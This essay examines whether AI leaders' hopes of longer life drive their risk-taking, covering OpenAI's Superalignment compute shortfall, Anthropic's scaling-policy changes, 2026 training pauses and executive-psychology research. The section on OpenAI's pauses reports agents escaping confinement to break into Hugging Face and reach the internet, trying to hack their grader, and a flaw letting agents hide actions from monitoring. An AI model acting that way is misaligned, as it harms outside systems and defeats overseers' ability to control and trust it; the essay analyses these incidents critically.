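Suppose Marsh, the invented chief executive, entered the industry at 45 because she wanted to reach 150. Thirteen years later a rival announces a launch for Wednesday, and she moves hers to Tuesday. Her messages that week will be about the rival. The rival explains why she launches on Tuesday and not a month later, but she would never have run a company building AGI without the hope of a longer life.

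Release decisions can help explain why a company launches on a particular day, because rivals' plans change from one launch to the next. Investigators can check whether the timing changes with those plans, as it did in November 2022 and seems to have done in May 2024. A founder's hope of living longer changes much more slowly, and he has already chosen to build AGI by the time of a launch. To learn why he chose it, investigators would have to examine what he wanted when he started, or compare him with people who had the same opportunity and did something else.

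The reply protects the survival view but takes away some of its force. If the hope never affects a launch, critics can't use GPT-4o's rushed week of testing as an example of a leader endangering other people to save himself, since anyone in his position, facing the same rival, would have done the same. They could then accuse him of choosing a dangerous industry for a selfish reason, but not of running his company more recklessly because of it.

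The hope of a longer life might add to a leader's eagerness to beat a rival. He might then cut three weeks of tests when a colleague without that hope would cut one, which would put the public at more risk. The launch would still fall on the day before the rival's, and his messages would still mention only the rival. The records of GPT-4o and ChatGPT can't rule this out, because they cover one set of leaders under one set of pressures. The calculation for a man of 39 makes it unlikely if he acts on his odds of survival, but a strong fear of death might affect him in ways that no calculation captures.

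These releases are also a poor test of how much danger a leader would accept in exchange for a longer life. Nobody at OpenAI or Google is on record warning that ChatGPT, Bard or GPT-4o might kill everyone. Their critics worried about false answers, harm to individual users and careless release procedures. A leader who skips a week of tests on a model he expects to pass may be much more careful with one he thinks could kill him.

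## Decisions on safety spending and on pausing

A leader's decisions about the systems he calls dangerous are a better test of his motives than a launch date. Long-term safety researchers try to control AI that nobody has built yet, and a training pause delays the strongest models. Those systems might also cure ageing, so a leader who hoped to live for centuries would have more at stake in these decisions than in the timing of a chatbot release.

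A developer who hoped AI would lengthen his life, and who had thought the bet through, would spend heavily on safety throughout and accept short delays near the end, as Bostrom recommends. An underfunded safety team is therefore evidence against this calculated motive. A late pause fits the motive, but people who fear harming others or being blamed would also pause late, because that is when the danger becomes hard to ignore.

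### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI wrote that such AI could help solve many of the world's most important problems but might also lead to human extinction, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. It promised the team a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". A leader who expected superintelligence to save his life should have wanted this team, because the same system could kill him if people failed to control it.

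*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI never kept the promise, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team, which had about 25 members at the end, repeatedly asked for more chips. OpenAI's leaders turned it down, even though the team's total was far below 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The promise was vague from the start. It covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how the computing power would be spread over the four years. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would fit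 the schedule that left most of the computing power until the fourth year, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the first year was over.

Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "shiny products" had come before safety, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. At the time, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that rule and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Still, Leike may have believed he was risking a lot of money, which makes his complaint more credible. But he had just lost a long argument over resources, and he might not have given the other side's reasons fairly.

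Keeping the promise would have reduced a healthy leader's own life expectancy very little. If progress depended only on computing power, which is unrealistic, giving up a fifth of it would stretch a five-year route to AGI to six and a quarter years. A person of about 40 has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying in those extra 15 months. If the risk of catastrophe is 25%, the team would have been worth the computing power to a leader of that age if it cut the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the risk is 2%, Altman's old figure for extinction, the team would have had to remove about 15% of that risk. That is harder, but not an absurd hope for a team with so much computing power.

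OpenAI's leaders may have thought the research wouldn't work. Altman told The New Yorker that much of traditional AI safety didn't suit his "vibes", Tech Brew reported. When Leike left, Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn understood as a move from theoretical work on future models towards tests of models under development. Even a leader who wanted to live for centuries would have denied Superalignment resources if he considered it useless. He might also have saved computer chips for after AGI exists, when Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest. But a leader who planned to spend heavily on safety later would have had good reason to keep the team together. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including Schulman.

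Office politics may explain the shortage better than either view. Five of Kahn's sources said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost Sutskever, the only person with enough standing to argue for its chips. Nothing suggests that anyone's hopes of a longer life changed that month. Another source said the shortage dated from the beginning. If so, the failed attempt to remove Altman can't be the whole explanation. Altman's role is also unclear, because Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team that its requests had failed, and Murati was among those who made the decisions.

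If survival hope shapes developers' decisions, safety's share of a company's resources should rise as AGI gets closer. No reliable public figure exists for that share at any frontier developer, whether in staff, money or computing power. The estimate of 1% to 2% covers one team at OpenAI. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them, but he gives no number in that passage. Even a published number would depend on what the company counted. For example, stopping a model from explaining how to make a bomb also makes the model easier to sell. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

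### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels of danger and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, though not necessarily with the same promise to pause.

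On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped it, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests could no longer establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge and slower studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had described a standard of security against the most capable hacking organisations as "currently not possible".

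The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that a developer who paused while others carried on would leave the least careful companies to decide how fast AI advances, and that careful companies would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. According to Semafor, a board member defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to binding the company in advance.

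OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a risky system without comparable ones. This makes sense for a company worried about losing customers, but much less for a leader worried about his own survival, since a second risky system doesn't make the first any safer.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy lists cases in which the company would still delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic would delay until its own were at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant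 effort to match it but no delay. The appendix was still in place in July, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

These conditions are a useful test because they are nearly the opposite of what someone impatient for a cure would choose. If Anthropic stopped while far ahead, everyone would wait longer for whatever its AI might discover, but if it stopped while several rivals were level with it, the cure would arrive at nearly the same time anyway. An impatient leader would therefore prefer to pause when rivals were close, whereas Anthropic has promised to pause mainly when they are not. Competition easily explains this, but so does a more patient hope of survival in a leader who doesn't trust his rivals to build superintelligence without killing him.

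In the new policy, Anthropic also committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months that explain whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify the risks. If it ever accepts more danger for the sake of medical progress, that reason should appear in these reports, at least in its publicly acceptable form, as a benefit to other people's health.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Axios traced the decision to a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

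The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their confinement. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

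The 11-day pause looks worthwhile for anyone who wants to live a long time. A healthy person of 40 has about one chance in 13,000 of dying in 11 days, and in that time OpenAI closed several routes by which a dangerous system might have escaped. But such a person would probably have waited longer, because at a 25% risk of catastrophe, each further day was worthwhile if it reduced the risk by as little as 0.0005 percentage points. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. A leader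 who cared above all about surviving would have gained by waiting for them to check. Competition is a more likely reason than hope of a longer life for restarting as soon as the company was satisfied with its own repairs.

Fear of legal trouble could also have prompted both pauses. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. A company that stops, looks for the fault and repairs it can more easily argue that it took reasonable care. OpenAI's staff were uneasy as well, and between the two pauses Pachocki published his warning about scaling at full speed. Public evidence doesn't show how much each of these pressures mattered, and OpenAI's leaders may simply have been alarmed by what their agents had done.

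### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

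He opened with medicine and wrote, "I feel the urgency personally." He mentioned his father's death and his own early-stage cancer, which "would not have been treatable even fifty years ago". In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he began his career hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family and himself, and that he joined the field of AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up that work.

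These two passages weaken the inference that Amodei thinks more about other people's deaths than his own, which was based on his silence about himself in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He has had a potentially fatal disease and counts it among his reasons for wanting faster medical progress, but that isn't the same as hoping to live to 150. He was describing a cancer he had already survived, and he put his father's death first. He also wrote both passages for the public, 12 years after he entered the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to start his essays with stories about AI's great potential, so he may have mentioned his illness partly to show readers that he isn't against the technology.

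Amodei stated his medical hopes while arguing for delay. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The reduction he expects is much larger than the calculations require, whether his motive is to benefit himself or everyone now alive. At a 25% risk, a two-year delay is worthwhile for a healthy person of about his age if it cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points, and for people now alive as a group if it cuts it by about 1.1 points. Someone whose past illness had raised his yearly chance of dying fourfold, to 1%, would need a cut of 1.5 points.

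Amodei's reason for slowing down now rather than earlier is close to Bostrom's. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them to learn about later dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he would use the time for operations, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), studying what goes on inside models, and testing. Someone planning to live for centuries would reason this way, but so would someone who wanted each month of delay to improve safety as much as possible for other people's sake.

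#### The share sale and the staff

Many readers thought Amodei had a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial incentives make the dangers worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. It was preparing to sell shares, boasting of a possible $30 trillion market, and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. A company in front has less to lose if everyone slows down, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentioned the cynical reading that Amodei's essay was marketing for the share sale, but preferred to take him at his word.

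The marketing theory isn't convincing by itself. Anthropic's valuation depended on fast growth, and a chief executive who tells investors that his product must improve more slowly puts that valuation at some risk. But the only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which is a small burden compared with a delay.

Staff pressure fits the timing well. Amodei's essay came out on 12 September, four days after Coxon announced his resignation. Hubinger, who is still a senior employee, backed Coxon and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on course to find one. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful can't easily ignore that. But Amodei may well have started writing before Coxon left, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps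 to pace AI development*, Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to a photograph caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait might get longer over time. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

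Unlike OpenAI's pauses, these steps were not prompted by a new incident. They also can't have been advertising for the share sale, which was already over, although a cynic could answer that Amodei waited to announce the restrictions until the investors had paid. Six weeks is costly for a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz, judging Anthropic's wider conduct, concludes that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

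Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a delay of 14 days per generation of models so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, in which case the delays would give everyone 84 more days of life. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

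Amodei also proposed a law that would make every company wait much longer, initially 60 to 90 days. If there are six generations, as Häggström assumes, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei had asked for in September. So he seems to know roughly how much delay he wants, and he offers less than a quarter of it if Anthropic has to act alone.

Amodei prefers a law that delays everyone to waiting alone, which is some of the best evidence against the idea that impatience for a cure sets Anthropic's pace. Someone afraid of dying before the cure arrives should prefer to wait alone, because rivals would keep working and the treatment would hardly be late. A leader worried about rivals would prefer the law, as Amodei does. The evidence would be stronger if the law had been likely to pass. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins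 AI wins", so Amodei could ask for the law with little risk of having to obey it soon.

The evidence doesn't count against a patient hope of survival. Amodei wrote in the second essay that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first, because the benefits were great, and because he believed that people could build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that they couldn't. A man who hoped that AI would save his life, and who feared a careless rival more than a short wait, could have written this, but so could a man who expected to die at 85 and wanted other people's children to be safe.

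### What would tell the motives apart

Survival hope and ordinary fear of harm both predict that leaders will become more careful as their systems become more dangerous, so we can't tell from the late pauses of 2026 which motive was at work. We might be able to tell from the kind of danger that frightens a leader. Someone thinking only of his own survival should react strongly to dangers that could kill him, such as a model that could help terrorists start a pandemic, and weakly to damage to other people's property. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, but nobody was hurt. Amodei's example of what a stronger swarm might soon do was economic damage. Neither threatens a chief executive's life, though companies get blamed for such harm and decent people want to prevent it.

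This is only slight evidence that the leaders were motivated by fear of blame and concern for others, because they also treated these incidents as early signs that they might lose control of stronger systems, which could kill them along with everyone else. Clearer evidence about their motives would come from a pause over a danger that threatened only strangers, or from one that a leader ended early because he had fallen ill.

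In the table, "patient" means willing to wait for a safer system, and "impatient" means afraid of missing the cure.

| Decision | Incident behind it | Rivals or money | Blame, liability or regulators | Staff pressure | Survival hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI underfunds Superalignment (2023–24) | None | Good explanation, along with office politics | Poor explanation | Staff wanted the opposite | Poor fit, unless leaders thought the research useless |
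| OpenAI's clause about rivals (April 2025) | None known | Good explanation | Poor explanation | None known | Poor fit |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | None | Good explanation, and the one Anthropic gives | Lack of regulation was one of its reasons | None known | Fits a patient leader who distrusts rivals, not an impatient one |
| OpenAI's two-week pause (August 2026) | Attack on Hugging Face | Favoured carrying on | Good explanation | Possible | Fits, but so does fear of harm |
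| OpenAI's 11-day pause (September 2026) | Model reached the internet | May explain the quick restart | Good explanation | Possible | Fits, but a longer pause would fit better |
| Amodei's first essay and outside evaluators (September 2026) | Attack on Hugging Face | Possible, with Anthropic ahead and a share sale coming | Possible | Fits the timing | Fits a patient leader, not an impatient one |
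| Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay (November 2026) | None | Explains why the wait is so short | Possible | Possible | Fits a patient leader, not an impatient one |

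## Comparing people and firms with and without the hope

If the hope of a longer life makes developers take more risks, those who have it should take more than those who don't, provided they see the same danger and face the same rivals. Few pairs of people meet that condition, but some cases are still informative.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was once in more of a hurry than any of today's chief executives. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first wrote as a teenager in 1996 and later revised, he complained that 150,000 people were dying every day. He wanted the singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people transform the world, to come as soon as possible, and he called reaching it the meaning of life for the time being. In 2000 he co-founded a nonprofit to build such a machine.

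Eliezer Yudkowsky now wants to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. In autobiographical posts from 2008, he wrote that he once assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In the early 2000s he came to think that it would pursue whatever goals it had, and that most goals would be fatal to people. In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, he wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die, and he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

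Yudkowsky turned against developing AI quickly because his opinion of the danger changed, and he still wanted a longer life. In *You Only Live Twice*, a post from December 2008, when he was already warning about AI, he urged readers to arrange for a company to freeze their bodies when they died.

On Bostrom's figures, a selfish person with Yudkowsky's hopes could have made the same change. Someone who put the risk at 99% could expect only 14 more years of life from an immediate launch, against 40 if nobody ever launched. If he put it at 90%, he would prefer an immediate launch to none, but he would do better still to wait if delay made the launch safer. With a 0.25% yearly chance of dying, he would gain from a year's delay that cut the risk by as little as 0.025 percentage points, and the higher he put the risk, the smaller the cut needed to justify waiting.

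So Yudkowsky's history disproves the simple claim that people who want to escape death will want AI quickly. It is weaker evidence against the claim that hope raises the risk a person will accept, because his estimate of the risk changed so much that it would have outweighed any such effect. He has also never run a frontier developer or answered to its investors. In the early essay he counts the whole world's deaths, so even his early wish for fast AI may have come more from concern for other people than for himself.

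Public arguments about extinction mostly concern the kind of belief that Yudkowsky changed. In their study of Lex Fridman's podcast, Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and much less about values. If optimists were simply more willing to take risks for a longer life, we would expect more disagreement about values, although few guests would admit to that motive on a podcast.

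### Leaders who hurry without it

Musk spoke against life extension before he founded an AI company of his own. In 2021 he said it was important for people to die because "most of the time people don't change their mind, they just die", according to The Week's *The billionaire-led quest for immortality*, which took the remark from the website Futurism. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months, and that July he announced xAI.

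If Musk meant what he said in 2021, he started a frontier developer without wanting the longer life that critics think motivates such people. He had no obvious commercial reason to say it. His quarrel with Page and his emails about DeepMind show that he had worried for years about who would control AI, which better explains why he started the developer. However, he objected to a society in which nobody dies, and he could have held that opinion while still hoping to escape death himself.

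Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, isn't known for any interest in longevity either. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Within days the chatbot was sending threats and declarations of love to some testers, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Nadella had taken a risk on an immature product, and the reason he gave was competitive. In its 2025 financial year Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI.

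Amazon and Google each passed from a founder with an interest in ageing to a successor without a known one. Jeff Bezos invested in Altos Labs and in Unity Biotechnology, which tries to clear worn-out cells that build up with age. He handed Amazon to Andy Jassy in 2021, and under Jassy the company planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025, mostly on AI. At Google, Page started Calico, but Sundar Pichai was in charge when the company rushed out Bard. If the founders' hopes of a longer life had set the pace, we might have expected both companies to slow down under their successors. Google may have done so for a while, because Pichai took over in 2015 and the company began to hurry only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Jassy had run Amazon for little more than a year by then, so the new competition could have hidden a modest effect of his arrival.

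Some leaders who fund longevity research move just as fast. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, has given millions to research on ageing, and in 2025 Oracle agreed to build enormous data centres for OpenAI. Leaders with and without an interest in longevity both spend heavily, so that interest can't be necessary for speed. Spending on data centres is an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because a company could build them quickly and still test its models carefully.

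A strong wish for a longer life doesn't lead everybody to AI, either. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson takes more than 100 supplements a day, eats nothing after 11 in the morning and goes to bed at 8:30, according to The Week. He has used an algorithm to manage his diet, but he hasn't founded a company to build AGI. He may lack the money or the skill for it. Still, by Bostrom's arithmetic, a selfish person who hopes for centuries of life should do roughly what Johnson does, which is look after his health and let others build AGI.

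Funding longevity research is a poor marker of whether someone hopes to live longer, because some funders may be seeking a legacy. Aleks Krotoski, a BBC reporter, told the Guardian that the billionaires who fund this research see death as the next problem to solve and expect glory for whoever solves it. If she is right about even some of them, any comparison that sorts leaders by their investments will put some people in the wrong group.

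### The same leader at different times

Comparing the same person at different times removes some of these difficulties, since his upbringing and temperament stay the same. Musk became more favourable to longer life between 2021 and 2026, when he called ageing solvable and then said an age of longevity was coming. If critics are right, his company should have become more reckless.

It would have been hard for xAI to speed up much. By its own account, the company built a computer with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, well before Musk's cheerful remarks about ageing. In September 2026, after he had made some of those remarks, he publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down. Agreeing didn't commit him to anything, but a newly impatient man would probably say the opposite. Musk's opinion may not have changed much, either. He could have softened his objection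 to very long lives without ever caring greatly about the subject.

Altman remained interested in longevity while OpenAI's policies changed. He was still a likely investor in Retro in 2025, and by then OpenAI had shortened its safety tests and disbanded the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. A steady interest can't explain why the policies changed, although it could have made Altman more willing to go along with each change.

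The timing of Altman's change of view about uploading gives critics a better argument. In 2018 he expected a computer to preserve his mind. By late 2025 he no longer liked the idea and accepted that he would die, and in 2026 OpenAI paused its training twice. A loss of hope followed by greater caution is the pattern described on the highest step of the ladder of evidence.

But that step also requires everything else to stay much the same, and it didn't. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the first pause came within weeks. Nobody knows when Altman gave up on uploading, and it may have been years earlier. If it was before April 2025, the reports of shortened tests appeared after he lost the hope, which is the reverse of the order the comparison needs. He also still expected to live well past 80, so he had lost only the more extravagant part of his hope.

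### Too few leaders to compare

These cases involve about ten people, who are not a random sample. They are famous, they talk to reporters, and writers on AI know their stories. A quiet executive who wants to live forever, or one who turned down a job in AI because he feared death, would not appear among them.

Even perfect information about the leaders of the five frontier developers would tell us little about whether the hope makes them take more risks. Suppose we ranked the five companies from most to least reckless. If only one leader had the hope and his company ranked first, chance alone would produce that result one time in five. If two leaders had it and their companies took the top two places, the odds would be one in ten. Researchers usually want odds below one in twenty before they take a pattern seriously, and no ranking of five companies can reach that.

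A general taste for risk could also create a false link between interest in longevity and interest in building AI. In a survey reported in *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point went with 0.2 more points of agreement that AI development should continue, and the large number of answers made the margin of error tiny. The survey had no question about longer life, but people who like risk may well be keener both on unproven drugs and on building AI. If Altman's experiments on himself and any chances he takes at OpenAI both come from a general taste for risk, his feelings about death need not explain either.

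### Asking people directly

A survey can reach far more people than there are AI chief executives. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, came close to asking whether the hope of a longer life changes how much risk people accept. Readers chose the lowest probability of doom at which developing AGI would be unacceptable. The post listed factors they might weigh, including whether a good outcome would give people now alive an indefinite lifespan.

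The median answer was 1%. Only five to seven people answered, as the author acknowledged, so the figure is almost no evidence of what the public, or even the forum's members, think. The poll also didn't record who hoped for a longer life, so there is no way to check whether those people accepted more risk.

The comments are more useful than the median. One participant put the limit at 80% and mentioned that AI might quickly solve ageing, along with poverty and factory farming. By "doom" he mostly meant people losing control of the future but living on, perhaps very comfortably, so his answer is weaker evidence of the trade critics suspect than it first appears. He thought mass death much less likely, and he wanted developers to pause once they reached AGI. Another commenter replied that no benefit, not even immortality, entitles anyone to gamble with everybody's life. The two might have given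 closer numbers if the poll had asked only about extinction.

Attitudes to technological immortality also depend on beliefs that have little to do with AI. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* finds that ordinary people's beliefs about an afterlife and the meaning of life predict whether they approve of copying a mind into a computer. A survey of AI developers would need to ask about such beliefs, because someone who expects to go to heaven has less to gain from a cure for ageing and may also think differently from colleagues about risking other people's lives.

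An experiment would avoid most of these problems by assigning the hope at random. Researchers could tell half the participants to assume that safe superintelligence would let them live for centuries, and the other half that it would make everyone richer but leave lifespans unchanged. Both groups would then state the highest risk of extinction they would accept. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. Bostrom's formula predicts a large difference for selfish people, whereas Haggstrom expects most people to refuse the gamble either way. Participants with nothing at stake might answer differently from a chief executive, but if the hope made no difference to their answers, critics would have to explain why it should affect executives' decisions.

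### Executives' lives and their companies' choices

Larger samples exist for the related question of whether a chief executive's encounters with death change what the company does. This research builds on upper-echelons theory, which the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984. The theory holds that top managers face more information than they can absorb, much of it ambiguous, so their experiences and values affect what they notice, how they interpret it and what they decide. Two companies in the same market may therefore behave differently because different people run them.

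The theory is hard to test because executives choose many of their own experiences. A chief executive who flies small planes may run a bold company, but flying didn't necessarily make her bold. Executives also choose whether to invest in longevity, so those investments are hard to interpret for the same reason. Researchers therefore look for events that executives didn't choose, such as the death of a colleague.

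#### The death of a director

Chen, Crossland and Huang (2019), in *That could have been me*, examined what companies did after a board member died. They began with 755 deaths between 1990 and 2013 and kept those at public companies with complete records. They then paired each company with one where no director had died, matching them on size, profitability, the chief executive's age, and the board's size and average age. This left 89 deaths and 1,254 yearly observations.

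The method compares the change in a company's score for social responsibility after a director dies with the change in its partner's score over the same years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's score rises from 0.6 to 1.1 and its partner's rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Judging by the partner, the company's score would probably have risen by 0.1 anyway, so the estimated effect of the death is 0.5 minus 0.1, or 0.4.

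The real estimate was 0.372, which is 57% of the average score. The score adds up good marks for things like employee relations, product quality and environmental policy. The percentage is large because a typical company in the sample earned less than one good mark. The deaths led to roughly one extra good mark for every three companies.

Chen and colleagues think that a director's death reminds the chief executive that she too will die and makes her want to do more for others. Two results fit this explanation: the effect was larger when the director had joined the board during the chief executive's tenure and when the death was sudden, although only 12 of the 89 deaths were. Chief executives also joined slightly more nonprofit boards afterwards. But the researchers could not measure what anybody was thinking. Grieving staff or a reshuffled board might have produced some of the change, even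 though the analysis allowed for directors coming and going.

Scores rose clearly for employee relations, diversity and product quality, but the rise for community relations, human rights and the environment was too small to distinguish from chance. At the property company Jones Lang LaSalle, where a director died in 2008, the number of good marks rose from 4 to 11 in four years, almost entirely for its treatment of staff and the diversity of its workforce. The score counted only good marks, so a company could improve it without doing less harm.

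That limits what we can infer about AI from the study, because the people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe are mostly strangers to the company. If a director Marsh had appointed died suddenly, these results would lead us to expect a better health plan for her employees before a longer set of safety tests. They give no reason to expect her to cut the tests to reach a cure sooner.

A separate study at Rice University found that thoughts of death may make executives more cautious. McKnight's Senior Living reported that the researchers looked at 296 deaths of independent directors at large American companies between 2002 and 2012. Chief executives who had served with those directors later bought fewer companies, particularly if the death was sudden. Acquisitions are expensive, risky and exhausting, so the executives may have wanted a quieter life. An AI leader who reacted the same way would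 be more likely to slow down than to race.

Competition may prevent executives from acting on such feelings. Chen and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in highly competitive industries and where investors watch closely. The AI industry is highly competitive, but several founders have unusual control over their companies, so they may have more freedom than the typical chief executive in the sample. Amodei's history comes closest to the events in these studies, because his father died early and he has had cancer himself. He has called for a slower pace, but he also says that these experiences make him impatient for cures.

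#### Disasters in childhood

Brushes with death can also make executives bolder. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) identified the birthplaces of 1,508 American chief executives who ran large companies between 1992 and 2012. They matched these with county records of earthquakes, hurricanes, floods and other disasters to work out how many people the disasters had killed nearby when each executive was between 5 and 15.

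The effect depended on how bad the disasters were. The table compares executives who grew up near disasters with those whose childhood county had no fatal disaster.

| Company policy | Moderate number of deaths nearby | Extreme number of deaths nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to the company's size | 3.4% higher | 3.7% lower |
| Cash in reserve | Less | More |
| Acquisitions | More | Fewer |
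| Acquisitions in unrelated businesses | More likely | Less likely |
| Swings in the share price | Larger | Smaller |

Bernile and colleagues suggest that children who live through a disaster without seeing the worst of it learn that danger is survivable, while those who see many deaths learn to fear it. Shareholders did worse under executives who had seen moderate disasters as children, whose acquisitions drew worse reactions from investors and whose companies were more likely to go bankrupt.

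The researchers had to infer what the executives had lived through from the county where they were born, and some must have moved away. But the pattern disappeared when they gave each executive a random birthplace, and it held up when they compared executives from stricken counties with others of the same age from within 100 miles. At a small number of companies that changed chief executive, policy also shifted towards the newcomer's apparent taste for risk. But a board that wants the company to take more risk may choose a chief executive who will do so, so the board may have wanted some of that shift anyway.

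The study gives reason not to assume that fear of death makes all AI developers take more risk, or all of them take less. It also concerns financial risks that fall mainly on shareholders and lenders, and a leader who borrows aggressively may still be careful with a technology that could kill people.

#### Age

Bostrom's model implies that people should become more impatient for superintelligence as they get older, because they have less time to wait, but ordinary executives become less adventurous with age. In *The Acquisitiveness of Youth* (2013), the economist Soojin Yim found that a company whose chief executive was 20 years older was about 30% less likely to announce an acquisition. She attributed this to pay, because acquisitions tend to bring chief executives large, permanent raises, and younger ones have more years to enjoy them. The difference disappeared where executives could not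 expect such a raise.

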